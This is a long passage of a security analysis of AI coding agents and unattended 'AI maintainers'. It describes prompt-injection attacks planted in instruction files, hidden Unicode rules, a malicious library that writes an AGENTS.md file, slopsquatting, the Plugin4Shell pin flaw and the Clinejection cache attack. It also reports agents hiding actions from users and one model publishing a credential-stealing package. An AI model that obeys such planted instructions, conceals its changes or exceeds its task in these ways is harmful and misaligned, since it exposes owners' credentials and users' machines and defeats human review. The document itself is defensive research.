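Attacks placed in instruction files worked on seven of the nine models. Two attacks on each of these seven give 14 direct comparisons between the two locations, and in ten of them the attack worked from the file but failed from the pull request's text. For example, the attempt to steal the Gemini key failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when the instruction was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in all five when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md.

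Results this uniform are unusual for language models, and they might have depended on the exact wording. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of two attacks ten ways for each route, and ran each version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 attacks in instruction files succeeded, and all 20 in pull request text failed.

An attack not shown in the table uses the text of a pull request to run up the owner's bill, and it worked on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker fills the description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and gets the agent to produce a very long answer. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, each pull request cost the owner about $1.11, or $0.32 if the agent refused. Models that reject suspicious instructions may still follow this one because it only involves more of their normal work.

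The researchers repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting platform, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when delivered through the instruction file. Attacks through pull request text failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, attacks using the same text stole a credential in all five runs and corrupted the review in one of five. The researchers suspect the Hugging Face agent gives pull request text as much authority as the instruction file, but they did not check. They wrote both workflows themselves around Anthropic's coding agent, so the results do not describe GitLab's own AI product.

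### Instruction files the project has already adopted

Developers often copy instruction files from public collections or project templates, and an attacker can plant a malicious one there. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a developer adopts such a file. Its test program, AIShellJack, contains 314 attack instructions covering 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. It inserted each instruction into a coding-rules file, opened a project in the editor Cursor or in GitHub Copilot, and asked the agent to rewrite the code according to the rules. It then compared the commands the agent ran with the attacker's command.

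When Cursor selected the model automatically, between 67% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. In tests on one of the projects, attacks succeeded considerably less often in Copilot than in Cursor with the same model. The success rate with Claude Sonnet 4 was 52% in Copilot and 69% in Cursor, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 41% in Copilot and over 70% in Cursor.

These rates measure how often the agents ran the attack's command, and some commands only listed files or settings. An attack counted as a success even if the command did not achieve its purpose, although a manual check of a sample found that about 90% of the successes were complete. The researchers ran each test once and let the agents execute commands without asking for approval. Many developers would be reckless to allow this, but an AI maintainer that works unattended needs a similar level of permission.

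In a smaller test with 20 attacks, 17 succeeded when the command was labeled a mandatory first step in a heading, and none succeeded when it was described only as being for debugging. The test covered one editor and models from 2025, so it mainly shows that small changes in wording can turn a failed attack into a successful one.

Removing the agent's access to the command line did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues changed the attack so that the agent wrote the malicious command into the project's source code instead of running it, and in 88% of 314 tests the code contained the attacker's command. The command runs when the program is later started, which the test suite in an AI maintainer's workflow might do within minutes.

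A person can read an instruction file before adopting it and still miss instructions hidden in it. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, which Karliner's company, Pillar Security, named the Rules File Backdoor. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters. They have proper uses, such as joining letters in some scripts, but an attacker can also encode a message in them. A person sees a short, ordinary list of coding rules, while the model also receives the hidden message.

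In the demonstration, Karliner asked Cursor for a simple web page. Cursor produced a page that also loaded a script from an attacker's site, and did not mention the script in its reply. GitHub's page for reviewing pull requests did not show the hidden characters either. This demonstration also did not include a success rate.

Both companies initially put the responsibility on users. Cursor did not consider the problem a vulnerability in its product, and GitHub replied that users must review what Copilot suggests. On May 1, 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps only if somebody looks at the page, and in a project run by an AI maintainer, it might be that nobody does. But a program can detect invisible characters much more reliably than it can judge what a sentence means, so an unattended project can reject files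 that contain them. Rejecting such files would not have stopped the attack on the code review, because every word of that CLAUDE.md file was visible.

A malicious instruction file does more lasting harm once it is merged. Text in an issue affects the runs that read it, whereas the harness loads the instruction file at the start of every run, so a single merged change can influence every later repair and review, including work for honest users. If someone removes the bad code but leaves the instruction that produced it, the next run may write the same code again. Karliner adds that such files often survive when someone copies the project, so the instruction can spread to projects the attacker never touched.

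A stranger could propose a reasonable-looking addition to CLAUDE.md as a documentation improvement, and an AI maintainer might even merge it. A careful harness would treat the text as a stranger's until the merge, and as the owner's afterward. Isbarov and colleagues did not test this two-step attack, but they point out that restricting who can trigger the agent has no effect on a file that the project has already merged.

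### How far better models help

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks through instruction files, while older models from the same companies complied. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the comparison, also complied with both, and the evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are resistant is weaker than it appears. The problem may therefore not be disappearing as models improve.

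Each zero in the table rests on five runs per attack. If an attack really worked 40% of the time, it would still fail five times in a row in about 8% of cases (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Isbarov and colleagues use a standard method, the Wilson interval, to calculate the range of true rates that fits a result with 95% confidence. For zero successes in n runs, the upper end of the range is

upper limit = 1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²)

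With n = 5, this comes to 3.84 ÷ 8.84, or 43.4%. It would take about 380 failed runs in a row to lower the limit to 1%. Even then, the limit would apply only to the attack as tested, and a real attacker can try something else.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents in copies of real repositories. Participants controlled one piece of text, such as a comment, a configuration file or the description of a pull request. To succeed, they had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all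 scenarios, conceal that action from the user in its final answer.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was 2.5% in coding scenarios and 4.8% in scenarios where agents used other tools, such as email. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the correlation was weak and could have been due to chance. Resistance varied more with which company had trained the model.

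The 0.5% figure could make a project seem safer than it is, because it counts every draft that participants tried, including the bad ones. It mostly measures how long it takes to find an attack that works. An attacker can do the drafting in private and file only the version that works. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally fooled, at least half worked again. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker may not need to know which model a project uses.

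The requirement to hide the harmful action also lowered the rates. An attacker doesn't need to hide the action when nobody reads the agent's final answer. When only the harmful action was counted, the success rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the most resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. Outsiders usually have to guess these things, but they have less to guess on a public project, where anyone can often read the workflow and the instruction file. Trail of Bits learned how Copilot's input was laid out by filing an issue that asked Copilot to write it down.

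The models in the competition date from 2025, and developers have since reported much better results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The figures are the share of cases in a Gray Swan benchmark in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

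| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded over 99% of the time. The actual 63% suggests that some targets withstood repeated attacks while others gave way quickly. Project owners can't easily tell which kind of target their own workflow is.

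Such figures also depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna. This makes Luna the most resistant GPT-5.6 model in OpenAI's tests, although it is the least resistant in the table. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied just as much between settings. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against it in a restricted coding environment all failed, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards.

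Tests by a model's own developer can also miss attacks that an outsider finds. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that he found an attack that succeeds 80% of the time against Anthropic's coding agent with Opus 5, in the mode that Anthropic relies on to protect users from prompt injection. This figure comes from one researcher and covers one attack. Even if the average success rate across many attacks is low, one of them may work nearly every time, and an attacker needs only that one.

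If the lowest rate in the table, 2%, held outside the benchmark, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 projects would succeed on about 20 of them. Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

### An order the owner might have given

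Most of these benchmarks test whether a model ignores orders in text that it should treat as data. Instruction files are a harder problem because the model is supposed to obey them. A contributor might replace a project's test program and add the new command to CLAUDE.md in the same pull request, and an agent would need that command to check the change. The attacker who wanted Claude to overlook the flawed comparison also edited CLAUDE.md, but a project that really has a separate security team might have written the same sentence about comparison operators.

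A more capable model might find the sentence suspicious, since it arrives with the kind of code it excuses. But the model cannot tell from the wording alone whether the owner agrees, which depends on whether someone with authority has accepted the file. The harness can check this by loading instructions only from the main branch and showing the model the proposed version as part of the change under review. This would slightly inconvenience honest contributors, because the agent might run the old test command until the new file is merged.

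Deciding which files such a rule should cover is difficult because vendors choose which files their agents trust, and any list may become incomplete after an update. Isbarov and colleagues note that Google's agent also loads custom commands from another type of file in the repository, and that Anthropic's component supports custom tools written in two programming languages. They did not test these as attack routes.

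The rule also assumes that an owner has consented to any file on the main branch. In a project where the agent merges changes without human review, a stranger's edit to CLAUDE.md could reach that branch without any owner reading it. Such a project would have to stop the agent from merging changes to its own instructions, even if it lets the agent merge everything else.

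## Dependencies, plugins and setup scripts the agent trusts

An AI maintainer that ignored every instruction from strangers would still run a lot of their code. The runner usually has to install the project's dependencies to test even a one-line fix, and most of those dependencies have dependencies of their own.

Outside code gets onto the runner by several routes. The project lists its dependencies, and the package manager downloads them from a registry. Some package managers, including npm for JavaScript, also let a package supply an install script, which runs during installation, before the project has used the package. The agent may also follow the setup instructions in another project's README, for example to reproduce a bug.

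Plugins are add-ons that can give the agent new tools, connections to outside services, and skills. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes skills as bundles of plain-language instructions, scripts and metadata. Users install plugins from marketplaces. OpenAI has a public plugin directory for ChatGPT and Codex, and a team or a single repository can have its own marketplace.

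### What a malicious package can do

Suppose an issue asks the library that reads configuration files to support a new file format, and the agent finds a package that can parse it. If an attacker controls the package, it can do harm in three ways:

- **Its code runs on the runner.** When the agent installs or tests the package, the code can read and change files there and use any credential within reach.
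- **Its text steers the agent.** The package's README, its error messages or a file it writes can enter the model's input, and the agent may then act on them with its own permissions.
- **The agent adds it to the project.** The package becomes a dependency, and everyone who installs the library's next release gets it too.

A model that resisted every planted instruction would not protect the runner from malicious code, because prompt injection covers only the text that steers the agent. Harm to the runner and harm to the project's users can also occur separately. A package that the agent tries and rejects has already run its code on the runner, while one with a subtle flaw may do nothing there and harm only the users.

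Trent reports a case that the security firm Mandiant described in September 2026. An attacker took over an active session of an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. After the installation, the attacker released a self-copying program that spread across roughly 100 of the company's internal repositories and poisoned one of the company's own packages.

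### A library that writes the agent's instructions

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how a dependency can take control of Codex. The company's security testers wrote a small program in the language Go that prints "Hello, World!" and uses a library they had made malicious. They turned off the agent's internet access and asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". The attack then went as follows:

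1. Codex started the task in a new isolated environment, and the build step ran the library's code.
2. The library looked for an environment variable, a named setting on the machine, that indicates Codex is running. Without it, the library behaved normally, so a developer who tried it on an ordinary computer would have noticed nothing.
3. Having found the variable, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project's folder.
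4. Codex read this file as project guidance and followed it.

The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay at the start of the program and not to mention it in summaries, commit messages or the pull request. It also contained a claim that these instructions overrode the user's request. Codex added the delay and a code comment with instructions for AI summarizers to leave out the delay and describe the change as the user had requested it. The comment was meant for a second model that writes the pull request's summary.

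The delay was a harmless stand-in for something worse. A single demonstration on a tiny program can't show how often the attack would succeed. The attack also required a harness that accepts an instruction file nobody had committed to the repository. A harness that loaded such files only from the main branch would have ignored this one.

### Whether the agent makes a bad dependency worse

OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA partly agrees, because its attacker could already run code on the machine. OpenAI's point is hard to dispute for the demonstration itself, since the library could have put the five-minute delay in its own function or edited the program's source file directly, without involving the agent.

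The agent may have permissions that a dependency's code lacks. Suppose the runner has no internet access, and a separate program outside it holds the repository's token and submits the agent's finished work. Code from a dependency can't merge anything from inside the runner. It can alter a file, but the attacker must then hope that the agent commits the change without noticing it. An agent that has accepted the attacker's instructions will commit the change on purpose, describe it as routine and, if it is an AI maintainer, ask for the merge. Steering the agent therefore adds more to what an attacker can do when the runner is well isolated.

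The agent can also adapt an attack to a project that the attacker has never seen. A malicious library can easily add a fixed line to a file, but it would need much more elaborate code to find the login check in an unfamiliar program and weaken it without breaking the tests. An agent may need only a one-sentence instruction to do the same. Attackers have already used other people's agents to save themselves this kind of work. Pillar Security reports that in a campaign run from a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, the developer's own AI assistant sent out credentials after receiving a plain-language prompt. Such an attack contains less malicious code for a scanner to find.

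A change that the agent merges also stays in the repository after someone removes the dependency. Malware can persist in a similar way even if the model follows no malicious instructions. Trent describes versions of the Shai-Hulud worm, a self-spreading program, that add a command to Claude Code's settings. The command runs whenever a session starts, even after someone has uninstalled the original package. On a temporary runner, the altered settings would disappear with the machine unless the agent committed them.

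OpenAI's reply is therefore mostly right for a runner where the dependency can access the repository's token, because the dependency can then push code itself. But it is wrong for an AI maintainer whose harness denies the dependency that access and still accepts the agent's merge requests.

### A command that is not in the repository

In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated an attack in which the agent could not have read the harmful part beforehand. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, the attack begins when a developer asks an agent such as Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar project whose README contains normal-looking instructions. The project's Python package is designed to fail on first use and show an error message with instructions to run an initialization command.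 The agent treats this as an ordinary setup problem and runs the command.

The command starts a script that reads text from a record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. The attacker controls this record. The script runs the text as a command, which opens a connection that lets the attacker control the developer's machine.

The final command never appears in the repository, so neither a person nor a scanner can find it there. 0DIN's researchers say that the repository contains no malicious code, which slightly overstates the case. It does contain a script that runs whatever text an outside server returns, and a careful reader could object to that without knowing what the text will be. But some legitimate projects have installers that also download and run code, so a rule against all such scripts would block them.

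In 0DIN's attack, the error message steers the agent into running the command, and the downloaded text then executes without entering the model's context. Agents may be especially prone to this because recovering from errors is a large part of their job. An AI maintainer might encounter the same attack through a bug report, since these often link to a small project that reproduces the problem.

0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute, not only the command itself. This would help a developer who is watching, but in an unattended project a program would have to decide whether to run the command. That program would also have to run the exact copy of the text it had inspected, because the attacker's server could return something different the second time. 0DIN also advises developers to treat setup instructions and scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever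 their AI tool recommends. For an AI maintainer, that means trying out a stranger's example on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

Marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed version to protect users if it later turns malicious. Git, which most projects use to record changes, identifies each commit by a 40-character hash calculated from the commit's contents. The marketplace reviews one commit and records its hash, and the agent should then install that commit. If the plugin's author later changes the code, users keep the reviewed version until the marketplace updates the pin.

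Researchers at AIR Security found that four major agents did not enforce commit pinning, and published the flaw in September 2026 under the name Plugin4Shell. The agents asked git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit they had received (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

In Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, the weakness came from the way git handles names. Git allows a branch name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and if a name matches both a branch and a commit, git uses the branch. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository could name a branch after the pinned hash, put different code on it and make it the repository's default. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned commit.

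Google's Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result. It fetched the correct commit but then referred to it by a standard temporary name, which an attacker could also give to the default branch. Constantin says one extra check fixes both faults. After installing the code, the agent compares the code's actual hash with the pinned hash and stops if they differ.

The victim did not have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the unchecked step. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes AIR as explaining that the swap could reach installed plugins whenever the marketplace moved the pin. The marketplace might have reviewed a harmless new version while the agents installed something else. A workflow that installs its plugins on a fresh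 runner would have repeated the unchecked step on every run.

The attack required control of the plugin's repository. For the three agents with the branch-name fault, the repository's host also had to allow branches named like hashes. GitHub rejects such names, but Bitbucket and servers that companies run themselves allow them. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited its rejection of these names in its response, and AIR's researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. The number of exposed plugins depends on how many came from those other hosts, which can't be determined from AIR's published totals.

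Getting control of a repository seems to be the easier condition to meet. An attacker can publish a useful plugin and change it later. AIR had earlier built a plugin that spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. Attackers can also take over someone else's repository. AIR counted 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. AIR sells products that protect against these attacks, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. But the missing check was a real flaw, and both Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it.

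| Agent | Response to Plugin4Shell as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned: Google is retiring it and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

A correct pin guarantees only that users get the code the marketplace reviewed. If the review missed a flaw, every user gets it. A pin also doesn't cover anything the plugin downloads while it runs, so a pinned plugin could still fetch a new command each day, as 0DIN's script did.

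Estimates of how many skills are dangerous depend on the definition. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical problem in about 13.4% of the skills examined. Critical problems included carelessly exposed secrets as well as malware. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. One attacker accounted for more than half of these, largely by imitating known brands.

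Plugins can also connect an agent to outside servers that the marketplace never reviews. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in the open-source coding agent OpenCode that let a malicious tool server run code on a developer's machine during sign-in. OpenCode's developer fixed the flaw but said malicious servers were outside its threat model, the list of dangers it tries to defend against. The flaw affected Windows and Linux running inside Windows, so a runner with ordinary Linux would not have been affected.

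### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented names and publish malicious code under one of them. The next agent that invents the same name will install the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings.

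For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. This repetition matters because an attacker would waste effort by registering a name that a model invents only once.

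These rates are too old to apply to an AI maintainer in 2026. The study used earlier models and examined code written in one go, whereas an agent tries to install the packages it chooses. If a package name is unregistered, the installation fails and the agent can look for a real package. But once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, and an agent that treats this as proof that it chose correctly will carry on. A study of current agents would have to measure how often they still try to install a package with an invented name and how often they check who published a package before installing it.

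A model's choices among real packages can be predictable too. Tencent (2026) reports a widespread risk in agent-written projects that it calls "ghost dependencies". It argues that attackers can study how a specific model behaves in specific situations, then exploit known vulnerabilities or poison packages to get malicious code into that model's projects.

Documentation can also name a package that does not exist. Trent recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a security evaluation accidentally left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the real internet. The setup instructions in its fictional environment mentioned a nonexistent Python package. Treating the exercise as still a simulation, the model wrote a credential-stealing package under that name and published it on PyPI. In about an hour, 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, downloaded and ran it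 before PyPI's defenses removed it. An attacker who found a nonexistent package in a real project's instructions could register its name too.

On a public project, an attacker can open an issue that recommends their own package, perhaps as a faster replacement for one the project already uses. This attack doesn't require the agent to invent a package name, so an AI maintainer's checks on new packages may matter more than how often its model invents names.

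### Which remedies stop which harm

Projects have four common defenses against malicious packages. Each of them covers only some of the harms.

| Remedy | Code runs on the runner | Text steers the agent | Agent adds a bad package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with verified hashes | Stops a changed copy of a package already in use | Stops changes to the text inside that package | No protection: a malicious package also has a valid hash |
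| Disabled install scripts | Stops code that runs during installation, but not code that runs in tests or normal use | No protection, unless an install script would have written the text | No protection |
| Waiting period for new releases | Stops releases that somebody exposes within the period | Stops text in those releases | Stops newly registered names, but not ones registered long before |
| Approved package list | Stops packages that are not on the list | Stops text inside those packages, but not web pages or READMEs that the agent reads online | Stops unlisted packages, including those with invented names |

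Pinning exact versions, which NVIDIA also recommends, would have protected a project whose dependency turned malicious after the project adopted it. It would not have helped in NVIDIA's scenario if the library had been malicious from the start. The protection also depends on who can change the lock file, and in the Trail of Bits attack on Copilot, the agent itself changed it. An attacker who can get the agent to change a package's address can also get it to replace the recorded hash, and the attacker's copy will then pass the hash check. An unattended project therefore needs a check before merging that compares every lock-file change with a source the agent cannot edit.

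Pinning software to an exact version also preserves that version's flaws. OpenCode's developers fixed their flaw without publishing a security advisory, so projects on an older version would not get the usual alerts to upgrade. A workflow that stays on a version of Claude Code older than 2.1.179 still has the Plugin4Shell flaw, however carefully it pins its plugins.

Disabling install scripts would not have stopped either of the two demonstrations above. NVIDIA put its malicious code in an ordinary function of the library, and the attack in 0DIN's package began on first use. Disabling the scripts mainly helps by letting the project download a package and inspect it before any of its code runs. Some legitimate packages need their install scripts, though, so a project may have to make exceptions.

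An agent might also be persuaded to turn the scripts back on. In npm, this setting can be stored in the .npmrc file. Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Code now asks for permission before it writes to this and similar files, except in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If nobody is there to answer, the project must either refuse all such changes or use that mode. The prompt also covers only Claude's own writes, so malicious code that is already running could still change the file.

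Limited evidence suggests that waiting before installing new releases helps. Attackers briefly added malicious code to Nx Console, a VS Code extension with 2.2 million installs. ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension* reports that one marketplace removed the malicious version within 18 minutes and another within 36. A project that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided it, along with the package that Mythos 5 published. But waiting would have worked in these cases because someone noticed the problem quickly. NVIDIA's library did nothing unusual outside Codex, so a scanner that only ran it on an ordinary machine would have missed the attack, and the waiting period would have ended without a warning.

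Waiting also delays security fixes. A project could make an exception for releases that repair a known vulnerability, but the agent would have to confirm the fix in a public vulnerability catalogue. Otherwise, an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

An approved package list gives the most direct protection against invented names, because the agent can't install an unlisted package even if it exists. Trent recommends enforcing the list with an internal server that all package installations must go through. This is safer than writing the rule in an instruction file, which the agent might ignore or an attacker might change. The list must also cover each approved package's dependencies, since their code runs on the same machine.

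If the AI maintainer can add packages to the approved list itself, an attacker only has to persuade it to approve a malicious package and then install it. If the owner approves packages instead, they would only have to review requests for new packages, not every change. The list would not protect the project if an attacker took over an approved package and released a new version, so the owner would have to approve exact versions or combine the list with a waiting period for new releases.

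## Stolen credentials and malicious releases

An attacker can also exploit an agent's permissions without changing the project's code. A program is called a confused deputy when someone gets it to use authority that they don't have themselves. For example, a compiler on a shared computer might be allowed to write to the billing file to record how long each job took. If a user without access to that file names it as the compiler's output file, the compiler overwrites everyone's bills.

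An attacker who files a deceptive bug report can also make an AI maintainer a confused deputy, because the agent merges a patch that the attacker had no permission to merge. That patch stays in the repository's history, where anyone can find it, but an attacker with a stolen credential may leave no trace there. For example, the token that a project uses to publish releases lets an attacker upload a malicious version straight to the package registry without changing the source code.

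While the agent is a confused deputy, the attacker has to act through it. Once the agent hands over the token, the attacker can act directly until someone revokes it.

The credentials an attacker could steal vary by workflow. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may receive cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services, in addition to the repository's own token.

### How an issue title could reach Cline's releases

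Cline is an open-source coding agent that had announced five million installs by early 2026. Developers install it as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On December 21, 2025, Cline's team added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the machine running it. The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how a stranger could use this workflow to compromise Cline's releases, and described the attack in *Clinejection* (2026).

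The attack relies on the build cache, a store in which workflows keep downloaded dependencies so that the next run doesn't have to download them again. It would go as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title imitates an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package. The workflow pastes the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the package. Its address appears to belong to Cline, but the code comes from the attacker's fork. The package's install script runs immediately, so Claude has no chance to inspect it.
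3. The script fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub makes room by deleting the entries that have gone unused the longest, until the genuine dependencies are gone.
4. The script saves altered dependencies under the names of the deleted entries.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs in a job that holds the publishing tokens, and it sends them out.

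The junk is necessary because a workflow can't overwrite a cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. Until November 2025, GitHub removed excess entries only once every 24 hours. It then began removing them as soon as the cache passed its limit, which Khan says made this kind of attack much easier.

### Why a restricted token did not protect the releases

Cline's triage agent had far fewer permissions than an AI maintainer. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, the workflow could read code and write to issues but not push code.

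Those limits restricted what the job could do to the repository through GitHub, but they didn't cover the cache. Any workflow that runs on the main branch can write to the cache that other main-branch workflows read, even if its definition never mentions caching. The triage job could therefore pass files to the release job through the cache without having permission to change the release job itself.

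The release job was also a confused deputy, although it used no language model, because it held the publishing tokens and ran whatever code the cache returned under the expected name.

Cline also used separate credentials for its nightly versions, but a token from the nightly job could still publish a regular version. The two marketplaces for the editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and Cline published its nightly and regular extensions under the same identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of command-line release. Cline told Khan that its regular release workflow required a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure. But anyone with the token can upload to the registry without running that workflow.

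It is debatable whether Claude was a confused deputy here, because Cline had deliberately let anyone start it and had given it a shell. Rizwan writes that this combination is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". That is true of the effect, but Cline had invited strangers to have their issues sorted, not to run programs. The compiler's user was likewise allowed to choose an output file, but not the billing file.

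Cline could not have fully fixed the fault by letting only trusted users start the agent. If a maintainer had started it on a stranger's issue, the issue's title would still have reached an agent with the same shell access.

### From the report to the unauthorized release

Cline took 39 days to act on Khan's report, and did so only after he had published it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
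| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email |
| January 8 to February 7 | Khan sends three more messages, including one to Cline's chief executive, and receives only a ticket number |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release job fails in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing its credentials, but it deletes the wrong npm token |
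| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan by email that they hold working credentials for npm and for one of the extension marketplaces. Khan forwards the claim to Cline |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all its earlier publishing tokens |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a corrected version. It also marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the token |

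Cline had checked its work on February 9 using npm's page for managing the organization's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but this was misleading because the exposed token did not appear there. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works.

The program in version 2.3.0 was identical to the one in the previous release, but the intruder had added an install script that also put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The version remained current for about eight hours. The title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives a widely repeated estimate of the damage, but Cline's post-mortem gives no number. The same article reports that monitoring by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release about 14 minutes after publication, so the release would have stayed current for more than seven hours after that.

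### What remains unproven about the intruder

Khan tested only the first part of the attack. He copied Cline's repository, changed the workflow slightly to log more detail, and ran it with his own key for the model. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package and ran its script in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He reports no attempt to alter Cline's real cache or take its tokens. For those steps, he relied on Cline's public workflow files and his experience with the same cache technique in other projects.

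Cline confirmed the settings of the triage workflow and the shared cache. It also confirmed that the intruder made the unauthorized release with the token Cline had failed to revoke. But its post-mortem describes the cache as a route an attacker could have used, and does not establish how the intruder obtained the token.

Some evidence supports that route. In the suspicious nightly runs and one of the npm publishing runs, a clean-up step failed without producing any output. Khan recognizes this as a sign of his own publicly available cache-attack tool, which causes such failures when its changes don't fit the runner. Someone had therefore probably tampered with the cache before the flaw became public, but the failures don't show how the tampered files got there. Khan calls the triage agent "the most obvious path", though he says he can't be sure.

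The sender of the anonymous email claimed to have a working npm token when Cline believed it had revoked them all, and one did still work. But no public evidence so far shows that the same person sent the email, altered the cache and published version 2.3.0.

Other accounts leave out these doubts. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found. That is the most likely explanation, but the incident proves only that such an attack was possible and that someone misused an exposed publishing token. It is weaker evidence that a stranger's text manipulated the model on the real repository.

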